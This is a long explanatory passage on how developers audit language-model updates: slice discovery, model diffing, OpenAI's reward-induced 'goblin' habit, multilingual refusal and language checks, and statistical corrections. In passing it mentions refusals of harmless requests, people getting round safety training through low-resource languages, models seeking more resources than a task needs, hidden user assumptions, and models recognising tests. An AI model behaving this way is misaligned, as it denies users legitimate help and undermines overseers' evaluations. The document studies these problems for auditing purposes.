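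AutoSlicer can also compare the same slice under two models. To save time, it looks first inside the slices that came closest to statistical significance. On census data, a full search of slices with up to three properties covered 63,861 candidates. The prioritised search checked about half as many and used an eighth of the processor time, but reported at least as many problem slices. Even after dropping slices that lay inside others, it reported 374, which is too many to investigate one by one, so someone would still have to rank or group them.

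Both tools were made for tables, where every row already has attributes such as age or occupation. A chat log includes the app, the settings and perhaps the country, but auditors can search by topic or user's purpose only after someone has defined the categories and run a classifier.

### Grouping conversations by their content

Clustering doesn't need recorded categories. A model converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that inputs with similar content get similar numbers. Software then looks for groups of similar inputs on which the model under test often fails.

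*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely cited method of this kind for images and medical data. It is meant for cases where the data has no label for the slice that matters, such as X-rays that nobody had labelled by whether they showed a chest drain. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in these X-rays had learned to look for the drain, which is used to treat the condition, so they often missed patients who had no drain yet.

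Domino first embeds the images in a space shared with text, so that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". It then clusters the images using the embedding, the correct answer and the model's answer together, which favours groups that share both a theme and a type of error. Finally, it compares the centre of each cluster with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one as a description.

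In 1,235 test cases where the team already knew which slice the model did badly on, Domino found that slice 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed almost two thirds of the known slices, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no such slice exists.

The slices that such methods return can also mislead. Suppose a chat model fails on 5% of all prompts, including 50 of 1,000 about tax. A method that looks for similar failures might return 40 of those 50 along with 10 successful tax prompts. This cluster has a failure rate of 80%, and every prompt in it is about tax, but the model fails no more often on tax prompts than on prompts overall. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns about this problem and proposes a tool for collecting all examples that fit a description, so a developer can test the description on the complete slice.

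In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from discovered slices. They showed 15 participants 40 groups of photos that an object detector had trouble with, and asked them to describe where the detector did badly. They then checked whether the detector also did badly on new photos that matched each description. Participants were right more often with slices from Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, than with a random sample of errors. But a description that fitted more of the photos in a slice was not significantly more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same slice differently. A slice that looks coherent is therefore only a hypothesis, which the developer needs to test on new data.

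Domino would need some changes before it could audit a chat update, because a request for advice has many acceptable answers, whereas an X-ray has a correct diagnosis. A developer could replace the "correct or incorrect" label with the change in a reply's grade between the two versions and cluster prompts on that, but the results would be only as reliable as the grades.

### Comparing two language models with BehaviorBox

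When nobody knows what changed, there is no suitable score to search with, so the comparison has to start from the two models themselves. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) presents a method for this. It needs a large body of text and the probability that each model assigns to every word, given the words before it. The developer of an update has these probabilities, but an outside auditor often doesn't.

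The team used about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. They represented each word $w$ by 770 numbers:

$$\mathbf{x}_w = (\mathbf{e}_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2})$$

$\mathbf{e}_w$ is a 768-number embedding of the word in its context, and the last two entries are the probabilities from the two models. Two numbers would have little effect beside 768, so the team scaled them up until they made up 70% of the total magnitude. With less weight on the probabilities, the better model varied more within each group, while too much weight produced groups of words that had little in common except the gap between the models.

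The team then grouped the words with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few patterns in a fixed stock, here about 50 out of 3,000. Each pattern defined a possible group of up to 50 words, those on which it was most active. The team kept a group only if the median gap between the models' probabilities was a difference of more than 0.1 or a ratio of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the words in each group belonged together and wrote a label. A second pass checked the labels, and the team corrected or removed bad ones by hand.

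The BehaviorBox paper compared models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The comparison closest to a feedback-trained update was between the basic Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and its chat version, which had further training on human preferences. The chat version had clearly worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at 13.9 compared with 9.9. BehaviorBox still found 26 groups, and the chat version did better in 17 of them. One was "were" in phrases such as "if you were", and another was exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models were better at dialect and old-fashioned spelling. The comparisons between Llama and OLMo models of the same size produced the most groups, although their perplexities differed by less than 0.1.

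To check whether these differences carry over to text the models write themselves, Tjuatja and Neubig took eight words or symbols from the groups and predicted whether the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama or that of OLMo would use each one more. They had each model write 500 texts without a prompt. Six of the eight predictions held at the 5% significance level, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. A seventh did not reach significance, and the eighth concerned "morrow" (as in "to-morrow"), which did not appear in any of the sampled texts. In a larger set of 5,000 texts, it appeared 20 times in Llama's and never in OLMo's.

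This is good evidence that some of the groups reflect real habits. But the check covered only individual words and symbols, and the authors chose ones that were easy to count. Rerunning the autoencoder with a different random start also gives partly different groups. Many of the published groups concern tabs, file formats and library notices, which an auditor of a chat product would mostly ignore.

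A bigger limitation for auditing updates is that BehaviorBox measures how well each model predicts text that someone else wrote. It could detect that an update made exclamation marks more likely. It seems less suited to detecting that a model now confirms bookings that failed, because that depends on what the model generates in a situation that library texts hardly ever contain. Running it on logged conversations would bring it closer to the product, but I know of no published test of this kind, and a model that predicted those conversations better would not necessarily be better for the user.

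### Methods that describe the difference in words

Several recent methods compare the replies that two models write. This is called model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches that need only the replies. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, software clusters these lists, and a language model summarises each cluster in a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables". The other, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), passes the replies through a third model fitted with a sparse autoencoder and picks out the patterns that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

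Both approaches generated hypotheses from replies to 1,000 real user prompts. An LLM judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts for frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those cases in which it appears in the predicted model. When a shift is narrow, accuracy can be high even though frequency is low. In one test, on a model trained to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts.

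The team also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Both approaches found that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of the stable version's replies to 13.9% of the preview's. The approaches have different strengths. The language model's output described the purpose of the tables, while the autoencoder's showed more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language-model approach detected that the financial-advice model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens (words or parts of words) to 68.

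Kempf and colleagues also tested both approaches on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Neither approach found this assumption, because few of the prompts could reveal it. The team does not consider these methods ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

The choice of prompts is also the main obstacle to finding narrow shifts this way. A slice with 1% of traffic contributes about 10 of 1,000 random prompts. If the behaviour changes in 40% of those, only four of the thousand pairs contain the change, and a clustering step could easily discard them or merge them with something else. Running the comparison separately within each slice would help, but it would again require a list of slices.

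*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) looks for differences separately within each context. It typically gives a language model 20 pairs of replies from one context and has it propose a difference. A second language model then receives the proposed difference and one unlabeled reply to a new prompt, and scores how well the reply fits the description of each model. If the proposal is wrong or vague, the scores should not separate the two models. Using all replies to a given prompt for either proposing or testing, but not both, prevents near-copies from making a bad hypothesis look good.

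An assumption that never appears in a model's outputs may still be visible in its internal calculations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares these calculations directly between models, and reports that Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude 4.5 Sonnet to track how the model began to recognise that it was being tested. Model diffing could in principle have found the assumption about women, but it requires access to the model's internals.

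### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented example of a narrow shift that spread is ChatGPT's harmless habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the model picked it up.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

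With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger increase. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users had reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by product setting. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore

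$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it.

That was a strong clue, but it didn't establish the cause, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI found the cause in its training records. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Both outputs answered the same task, so users' interests could not explain the difference.

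Mother Jones attributes the reward to rankings by human evaluators. In its account, OpenAI says only that the signal was designed for the Nerdy personality, and doesn't mention evaluators or user votes. The case shows how a reward can create a narrow shift, but it is not evidence about thumbs-up votes in particular.

The count for all of ChatGPT had shown roughly when something changed, but not where. If every slice starts at the same level, the total rises by 175% whether goblins become 2.75 times as common for all users or 71 times as common in a slice with 2.5% of responses and no more common elsewhere. The breakdown by personality could distinguish these cases, and it led OpenAI to a particular piece of training. The personality met all three criteria for a useful slice, since the setting was on record, 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic is a huge sample, and OpenAI could change or remove the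 personality. OpenAI gives no breakdown for November, so it's unclear whether an earlier look would have found the source.

However, the habit was first found through complaints and a researcher who happened to have noticed the word, not through slicing. Breaking down factual accuracy by personality, for example, would have shown nothing unusual. The methods of Kempf and colleagues might have generated the description "uses more creature metaphors", particularly if someone had run them on Nerdy conversations alone.

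The breakdown could also have been falsely reassuring, because a third of the mentions already came from outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But when it tracked the words during training, it found that as they became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The company then reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit further.

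A chart of each personality's share of mentions can't reveal this kind of spread. Suppose there are 780 mentions per 100,000 Nerdy responses and 10 per 100,000 elsewhere, figures invented to match the ratio of 78. If both rates double, the Nerdy share stays at two thirds, so the chart looks the same even though mentions have also doubled elsewhere. Removing the personality would cut total mentions by about two thirds, but if the rate elsewhere then tripled, the total would return to its original level. An auditor who finds a bad slice should therefore also track the rate outside it from one version to the next.

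OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left the Nerdy responses out of the comparison. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

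Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

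## Checking languages and regions

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5, presumably in English. A similar habit in Korean could last much longer before anyone who works on the model saw it. Breaking results down by language reduces that risk, but a single score per language would mix four different faults:

| Fault | Example | What to compare between versions |
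|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | A Korean question gets an English answer | Share of replies entirely in the expected language |
| Worse answers | Korean answers contain more mistakes than before | Accuracy on tasks with known answers, and native speakers' choices between replies |
| Different safety behaviour | The model explains in Korean what it refuses to explain in English | Compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones |
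| Changed tone | Korean replies become too familiar | Frequency of phrases and forms of address, and native speakers' ratings |

A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. *LinguaMap* (2026) tested the open model Qwen-3-32B on multiple-choice exam questions. The model's average accuracy was higher when prompts mixed languages than when they used one language (60.5% versus 51.8%), but its score for replying in the right language was much lower (8.4% versus 45.2%).

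### Replies in the wrong language

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in that language. In another 4,500, the user asks in English for a reply in a different language. Software identifies the language of each line of the reply, skipping lines of four words or fewer.

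The benchmark has two main measures. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) looks only at the replies that passed the first check, and is the share of those with no stray foreign words:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{R - E_L}{R}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{R - E_L - E_W}{R - E_L}$$

$R$ is the number of replies, $E_L$ is the number with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ is the number of remaining replies with a stray word. On same-language prompts, Llama 3 70B had a line-level pass rate of 100% in English and 0% in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 100% in Korean, so this rate can move between 0% and 100% from one version of a model to the next.

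The word-level rate can mislead an auditor on its own. Suppose the old version puts stray English words into 20 of 100 Korean replies, and the new version writes those 20 replies entirely in English. The line-level rate falls from 100% to 80%, but the word-level rate rises from 80% to 100%, because the replies written entirely in English no longer count towards it. Marchisio and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is 88.9% for both versions. It's safest to read the line-level rate first.

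The benchmark has other limitations. Marchisio and colleagues cut replies off at 100 tokens, so they would miss a switch to another language later in a long answer. For languages written in the Latin alphabet, the word check looks only for characters from other scripts, so it would catch Cyrillic in a Croatian reply but miss an English word. The eight strongest models on same-language prompts, from three developers, all scored lowest in Indonesian. The software may sometimes mistake Indonesian for Malay, which is closely related. Such an error matters less when the audit compares two versions of a model in the same language.

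Foreign words can also be correct. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) gives technical names, programming code and language lessons as examples. A rule against all mixing would therefore penalise a Chinese reply for mentioning Python. Some models write out their reasoning before answering. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, which makes sense because many users read only the answer.

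### Users who mix languages

Many bilingual people mix two languages in the same message. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such prompts, including an English question about exercise that uses the Korean words for "warm-up set" and "workout". Native speakers first agreed on which language the user would expect in the reply. For 258 English prompts with Korean words, that language was English, but GPT-5.1 replied in English only 24% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 22%.

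Both models nearly always used the right language when the prompt named it, so the problem was guessing which language the user wanted when it didn't. The five models tested seemed to rely on superficial cues. They replied in Korean more often when the prompt contained more Korean characters or ended with a Korean word.

This error is the opposite of the one that dominates the older benchmark, where weak models drift into English. A test for unwanted English alone would miss it. A breakdown by language might also miss it, because a language detector would label some of these conversations Korean and others English, diluting the error in both groups. Mixed-language users should therefore be a separate slice. Asking them to state their preferred language is not much of a solution, since users did so in only 45 of the 335 real Korean–English conversations that Oh and colleagues examined.

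### Refusals and harmful answers

Safety behaviour needs two rates per language. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and the refusal rate on harmless requests shows how often it is needlessly cautious. Suppose a developer tests 200 requests of each kind in Korean:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 10 (5%) | 18 (9%) |
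| Harmless requests refused | 10 (5%) | 2 (1%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 95% | 95% |

The combined score doesn't change, although the new version fulfils almost twice as many harmful requests.

Grading can also go wrong. A program that detects refusals by English phrases such as "I can't help with that" misses refusals in Korean, so it can count them as compliance. Incoherent replies to harmful requests should have their own category, separate from refusals and useful answers, because an update that improves the model's Korean could turn incoherent replies into dangerous ones without changing the refusal rate.

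Translated requests are useful because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent should refuse in every language. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* cites earlier work in which people got around models' safety training by writing in languages with little training data. But translations of an English test set won't cover local slurs or scams, so native speakers also need to write some of the requests.

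A difference in refusal rates isn't always a fault. A model could reasonably tell an adult in Canada where to buy cannabis and decline to tell someone in Singapore, even if both ask in English.

### Why region is not language

Spanish has the same problem. In Spain, *coger* is the everyday verb for "take", while in Mexico it is vulgar. The emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. A model that used Spain's vocabulary and phone numbers everywhere could do well on a Spanish test set written in Madrid and still serve Mexican users badly.

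These two examples also need different slices. A Mexican living in Madrid may write Mexican Spanish but needs the Spanish emergency number. The user's own writing is the best guide to the variety of Spanish, and the account's country is a reasonable first guess for law and services. The conversation should override that guess when, for example, the user is asking on behalf of a parent in Mexico.

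An auditor can test legal and medical advice by asking the same question on behalf of users in different countries and checking whether the answer changes when it should. Melatonin is a supplement in the United States but a prescription medicine in the United Kingdom, so advice on how to get it should differ, while the explanation of what it does should stay the same. A local expert has to supply the correct answers, because an LLM judge may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model.

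Dialects and regional slang cause misunderstandings too. *RegioZH* (2026) tests whether a model can spot replies that misunderstand speakers of regional varieties of Chinese. In one question, someone says a livestreamer "planted grass" for them, which is mainland slang for making them want to buy something, and a mistaken reply asks about potted plants. In another, a person remembers going to a *kopitiam*, a Southeast Asian coffee shop, for a cup of *ti qiu*, a drink whose name literally means "kick a ball". A mistaken reply scolds the speaker for playing football indoors. A test with only standard Mandarin would include neither phrase.

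### Translated prompts and native prompts

Most multilingual tests are translated from English. Translation is cheap and gives every language the same questions, so a model that answers a question correctly in English but not in Turkish has a problem with Turkish.

A test translated from English covers what English speakers ask about. Its makers often also remove questions that depend on a culture, because these are hard to translate. The test therefore measures little about how a model handles local institutions, slang or forms of address. It also lacks messages that mix languages or omit accent marks, as real users' messages do.

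Translation can also introduce errors that are hard to notice in English. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026), people read AI translations of earthquake instructions. The English version told drivers who had stopped to "proceed cautiously". Of 48 Spanish speakers, only 12 took the translation to mean that they should drive on, and 35 thought it meant they should keep being careful. The same phrase caused no trouble in Chinese. Translating the Spanish back into English would probably not have revealed the problem.

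Prompts written by native speakers avoid many of these problems, but their difficulty can vary between languages. If Korean writers choose harder questions than French ones do, Korean will look worse even if the model is equally good in both. This matters little when auditing an update, because the main comparison is between the old and new versions on the same Korean prompts. An auditor can therefore use native prompts to look for regressions and translated ones to check whether a known fault also exists in other languages. Marchisio and colleagues combined the two types on a small scale, adding 100 native prompts in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean to their partly translated benchmark.

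### How reliable the judges are outside English

Few developers can employ native speakers to grade every reply in dozens of languages, so LLM judges and reward models do much of the grading. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested about two dozen of these models in 23 languages. Each language had around 2,870 test items, each with a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. Average accuracy across these languages was lower than in English, by 3% for LLM judges and by more than 8% for other kinds of reward model.

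Accuracy varied much more between languages for some judges than for others. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate judge, scored between 81.9% in Farsi and 85.2% in French. Tülu 2 13B DPO, an open model that also made the top ten, scored 73.6% in German but only 57.5% in Farsi, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These figures don't show how well the judges agree with native speakers. Gureja and colleagues machine-translated an English benchmark, removed some bad translations, and kept the original labels. If a Korean reader preferred the reply labelled worse because the other one had the wrong level of politeness, the benchmark would count that choice as an error. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* has a similar limitation, because it compares its reward model with GPT-4 Turbo rather than with people. The two models agreed on 87.3% of comparisons across 23 languages, with 512 replies checked in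 each.

A developer can have native speakers choose between pairs of replies, without telling them which version produced each one, and measure how often the judge makes the same choice. Native speakers also disagree with each other, so the fair standard for the judge is how often two speakers agree.

Even a judge that makes only random errors will hide regressions. If the new version's replies are truly better in a share $w$ of comparisons, and the judge is right with probability $a$, the judge will report a win rate of

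$$a\,w + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose Farsi speakers would prefer the new version in only 40% of comparisons. With a judge as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo in Farsi, the measured figure would be 43.6%. With one as accurate as Tülu, it would be 48.5%, which looks like a tie. Collecting more replies can make up for this, but matching a perfect judge would take about 44 times as many replies with Tülu and about 2.5 times as many with GPT-4 Turbo. Newer judges may be more accurate, but any remaining gap between languages would still make the audit least sensitive where the judge is weakest. The model may well be weakest in those languages too.

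### When the judge likes the fault

More replies don't help if the judge's errors all go in the same direction. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example, the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). It is a normal way to correct a misconception, but chatbots often use it to reject a claim nobody has made. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as the human texts in the comparison, although the humans had answered different prompts. Of 307 uses by the models, only four were wrong, but 52.8% were unnecessary.

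The team then edited the replies and had reward models and LLM judges compare the versions. Three of the five reward models preferred the original to a reordered "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the cases that weren't ties, even when the original construction was unnecessary. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, also tended to prefer the original construction when the context didn't call for it. Neither showed a noticeably stronger preference for it when it was needed.

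Suppose a feedback-trained update uses one of those reward models. The new version adds an unnecessary "not X, but Y" to 400 of 1,000 Chinese replies and changes nothing else. A score of 0.5 means no preference between versions, and a higher score favours the new one. The judges' scores for changed replies below come from Peng and colleagues, while the native speakers' score is invented:

| Evaluator | Score on the 400 changed replies | Score on all 1,000 |
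|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Native speakers | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Claude's ratings show an improvement and GPT's show almost no change, so even adding a second judge from another company doesn't expose the problem. Training with the reward model reinforced the habit, and the judge then rates it favorably in the audit. Rating 100,000 replies would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

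Counting the construction in both versions' replies would show the change, and native speakers could then say whether it bothers them. The experiment's labels call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 5.5 also initially decided which uses were necessary, though the researchers audited them afterwards.

### What preference training does across languages

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, a 2024 study of Aya-23-8B, showed that preferences in a few languages can improve replies in others. It also found that spreading training across more languages may weaken replies in English. The team trained the model on 50,000 prompts, either all in English or spread across 23 languages, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of paired replies without a separate reward model. Spreading the prompts raised the average win rate against the original model from 43.3% to 47.0%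 but lowered the win rate in English from 52.0% to 44.5%.

Many comparisons were ties, so the English replies still won more often than they lost. English had therefore gained less than before, but it was not worse than in the original model. The test used only 200 English prompts, and the 7.5-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. When the team used reinforcement learning instead, the English win rate was 53.0% rather than 47.5%. The gap is a reason to check English after a multilingual update, but it is weak evidence that adding languages harms English.

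Later results on how training affects language choice are mixed. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B often slipped into English, while a version with multilingual tuning almost always stayed in the right language. But Oh and colleagues compared two families of open models before and after preference training and related fine-tuning, and found that the trained versions were more likely to answer in Korean when the user expected English.

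Oh and colleagues then tried to correct this in OLMo 3.1, an open model, with 1,079 pairs of replies that rewarded the right choice of language. The training pairs included only English sentences with Korean words and Korean sentences with English words. The table gives the share of replies in the expected language:

| What the user writes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English with Korean words | 57.4% | 66.3% |
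| Korean with English words | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| A Korean instruction about an English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| An English instruction about a Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| English with Chinese words | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese with English words | 97.4% | 95.9% |

The unweighted average rises by 4.4 points, but one slice falls by 4.1. That slice had 540 prompts, and the drop is about 1.4 standard errors under the same simple assumption, so it may be noise. A developer who found this in an audit should test more such prompts before deciding. The gains for Chinese are more convincing evidence of transfer, because the training pairs contained no Chinese.

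The preferences in both the Aya and OLMo experiments came from models, not live users. Real votes would also reflect differences in how harshly speakers of each language vote, so these experiments can't show how large the gains or losses would be in an update trained on user feedback.

### "I will catch you steadily"

Chinese users have complained that ChatGPT keeps offering to talk about their feelings by saying 我会稳稳地接住你, literally "I will catch you steadily". The phrase became such a cliché that people made memes of ChatGPT as a giant airbag. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* summarises a Wired report on this by Zeyi Yang. ChatGPT has also used 砍一刀, a request to help "cut" a price that is familiar from ads for the shopping platform Pinduoduo. HK01's *AI口頭禪越睇越煩？*, a Hong Kong article about chatbots' pet phrases, lists "catch you steadily" among those ChatGPT uses.

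Nobody has established what causes the habit. Wilkins reports a suggestion that human annotators unknowingly favour familiar phrases during training, which makes a model repeat them. HK01 also mentions annotators' preference for polite replies and stock phrases in the training text. Neither article supports its explanation with training records, gives a count, or identifies the model version in which the habit began. It's therefore unclear whether any particular update caused it, let alone one trained on user votes.

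An English-only audit can't detect this phrase, and translating the Chinese replies only partly solves the problem. Yang's freer translation, "I'll hold you steadily through whatever comes", might seem kind to an English-speaking reviewer. An LLM judge that reads one reply at a time could also approve of it. Max Spero, a co-founder of the AI-detection company Pangram, told Wired that good writing stops being good when it appears ten times.

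The developer has to count phrases across many Chinese replies instead. Software can list the short strings of characters whose frequency rose most between the old and new versions, so nobody has to guess beforehand which phrases to check. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns that English word lists transfer poorly to Chinese, and recommends keeping the original text and using raters who know both the language and the task.

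Native speakers would then read the list and decide which increases matter. The phrase "I will catch you steadily" may comfort someone whose father has just died, but it is inappropriate in an answer about spreadsheet formulas, so it makes sense to count the two uses separately.

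## How many slices can be tested before chance findings take over

A list of the phrases whose frequency rose most after an update, or of the slices whose scores fell most, will have entries even if the update changed nothing. An auditor can therefore mistake noise for a real change, or miss a slice that really got worse. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely unless the auditor collects more data.

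### False alarms and missed falls

The usual test calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the observed one. Testing at the 5% level means raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%. If an auditor tests 200 slices this way and the update affected none of them, about 10 will still raise an alarm. If the test detects changes in both directions, about half of those 10 will be apparent improvements. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99.99%.

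Avoiding the opposite error takes enough data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test items needed, which in simplified form is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the fall the auditor wants to detect and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the versions for one item. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

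Suppose the share of good replies in a slice falls from 90% to 85%, and the two versions answer different prompts. Then $V = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.2175$, and the auditor needs about 680 graded replies per version. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many.

### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Testing both versions on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are easy for both versions and others are hard for both. If 7% of prompts change from success to failure under the new version and 2% change from failure to success, the success rate again falls by 5 points. The variance of the difference is now $0.07 + 0.02 - 0.05^2 = 0.0875$, so about 275 prompts are enough. If the two versions' successes were unrelated, the variance would be 0.2175 again, and using the same prompts would not reduce the number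 needed.

Pairing can also reduce grading. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that if both versions give the same final answer, the difference in their scores is zero, so neither answer needs grading. This helps with mathematics, but two replies to a request for advice will rarely be the same.

Sampling several replies to each prompt adds less precision than sampling the same number of replies to different prompts, because replies to the same prompt all depend on how hard it is. In an example from Miller, prompts range evenly from impossible to trivial. Six replies to each of 100 prompts then give as precise an average as one reply to each of 225 prompts, and even unlimited replies would only match 300 prompts. An auditor who treats the 600 replies as independent will raise too many false alarms.

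Related questions cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. With Anthropic's models, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the one calculated as if all questions were independent, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. For a mathematics test that repeats its questions in several languages, the true standard error was almost twice the one that assumes independence.

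Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit. Kaplan fine-tuned small open models on harmful advice and tested, among other things, whether they would seek more resources than a task required. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change detectable with 80% power was between about 3 and 11 points, depending on how variable the model's answers were. The AI classifier that graded the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would have helped much more than improving the grader's consistency.

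### What each correction guarantees

The simplest remedy for false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 slices, the threshold for each is 0.025%, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ rises from 1.96 to 3.66. Detecting the fall from 90% to 85% then takes about 1,760 replies per version, or about 710 paired prompts.

Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5% divided by 200, the next with 5% divided by 199, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never produces fewer findings.

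The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, averaged over many audits. It finds the largest rank $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $q\,r/200$, where $q$ is the accepted false discovery rate, and raises an alarm for the $r$ slices with the smallest p-values. The limit is guaranteed if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

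To compare the rules, suppose 10 of 200 independent slices really fell from 90% to 85%, and the auditor has 680 unpaired replies per version in each:

| Rule | What it guarantees | Expected false alarms | Real falls found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% risk of a false alarm in each unaffected slice | 9.5 | 8 of 10 |
| Bonferroni | At most a 5% risk of any false alarm | 0.05 | 2 of 10 |
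| Holm | Same as Bonferroni | 0.05 | 2 of 10 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, $q$ = 10% | At most 10% of alarms are false on average | 0.4 | 4 of 10 |

If an alarm only starts an investigation, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice, since wasting one investigation in ten does less harm than missing eight real falls. Any correction has to count every slice the auditor looked at. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to all comparisons so that users can't correct only for the ones they want to report.

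The number of replies needed per slice grows slowly as slices are added. With the 3,000 combinations of language, topic and user segment from the earlier example, the Bonferroni correction requires about 2,300 replies per version in each slice, compared with 1,760 for 200 slices. But the total rises from about 700,000 graded replies to almost 14 million. So there is no fixed number of slices at which chance findings take over. With proper correction, the limit is how many replies the developer can grade or, in a live test, how long it can wait for enough users.

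### Pulling small slices towards the average

Partial pooling deals with noise by combining each slice's own result with the average over all slices:

$$\text{pooled change} = \lambda \times \text{slice's change} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{average change}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

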